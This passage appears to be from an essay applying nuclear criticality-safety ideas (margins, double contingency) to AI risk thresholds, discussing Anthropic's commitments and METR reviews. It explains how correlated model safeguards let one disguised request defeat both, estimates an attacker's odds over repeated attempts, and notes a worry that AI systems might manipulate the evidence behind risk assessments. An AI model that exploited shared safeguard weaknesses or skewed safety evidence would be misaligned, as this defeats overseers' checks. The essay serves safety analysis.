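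Deliberate margins are the most promising substitute for a physical basis. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low even though they might have crossed the threshold, which it calls an "early warning" line. Subcritical limits also include a margin, so a plant that slightly exceeds one usually has no accident. The margin is valuable because the plant then stops and corrects the problem.

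Anthropic has committed itself to much less. Once a model crosses the research threshold, an outside body must review any significantly redacted risk report. The company also plans stronger security and comprehensive logs of its AI development. It promises to delay development only in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, so a threshold set early gives people time to act but does not ensure that they will. On 10 November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

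### Double contingency with two AI safeguards

Nobody can calculate how close a model is to causing harm, so developers rely heavily on layers of safeguards. A company might train one model to refuse dangerous requests and use a second to check its answers. In theory, an accident would then happen only if both safeguards failed, as the double contingency principle requires.

The principle also requires the failures to be independent, but two models may have been trained on much of the same text or even built from the same starting model. A disguised request that gets past one could easily get past the other, much as one bad calibration solution can make two checks in a factory fail.

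Suppose each of two safeguards misses one dangerous request in 100. If the failures are independent, both miss the same request about one time in 10,000. If one in ten of the first safeguard's misses has a cause that also defeats the second, both miss about one request in 900. Unlike a mechanical fault such as a leaking valve, a determined attacker can keep trying. In 1,000 attempts, the attacker would have about a 10 percent chance of getting past the independent pair at least once, and about a 66 percent chance with the pair that shares a weakness. Both chances would be higher if the attacker learned from failed attempts.

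"Unlikely" also means something different when someone is trying to cause the failure. Criticality engineers can ask how often a worker misreads a label, because the worker is not trying to cause an accident. An attacker looks for the rare input that defeats both safeguards, and that input stops being rare once somebody publishes it.

Developers can still use the principle if at least one safeguard does not depend on a model. They can check customers' identities, restrict who may use a dangerous feature, or cut a test off from the internet. Anthropic noted in its assessment of the July incident that the institute ran the test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. With both barriers removed, the model's behaviour alone was enough to reach a real target.

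The evidence about AI needs independent checks too. Kwa discloses that Claude, but no second person, checked the mathematics in the estimate of how much Claude speeds up research. Nothing indicates that this caused an error. But Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and warns that they might by then be able to manipulate the evidence. A person or an unrelated model would then have to repeat at least some of the work.

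### The search for a quantity that predicts harm

No AI quantity yet predicts harm well enough to anchor a limit as k does. Training compute is a crude guide, and benchmark scores directly measure only performance on the benchmarks. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists among the organisation's aims finding better predictors of dangerous abilities and understanding how benchmark scores relate to real-world abilities. For most of the harms they worry about, developers also have no equivalent of the step-by-step approach that physicists could use to measure the critical point.

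The best candidate for such a threshold is the change in the pace of AI research from one period to the next, because there is a natural boundary between progress that keeps accelerating and progress that does not. Evaluators cannot yet measure this change precisely enough. If two successive estimates had independent errors as large as those in METR's main estimate, the pace would have to change by a factor of about 2.1 before evaluators could reliably detect it. If the pace had already doubled, it would have to exceed four times its original level before they could be confident that it was still accelerating. This supports Anthropic's decision to act on what it expects, but it also gives outsiders a strong reason to see the forecasts behind that decision.
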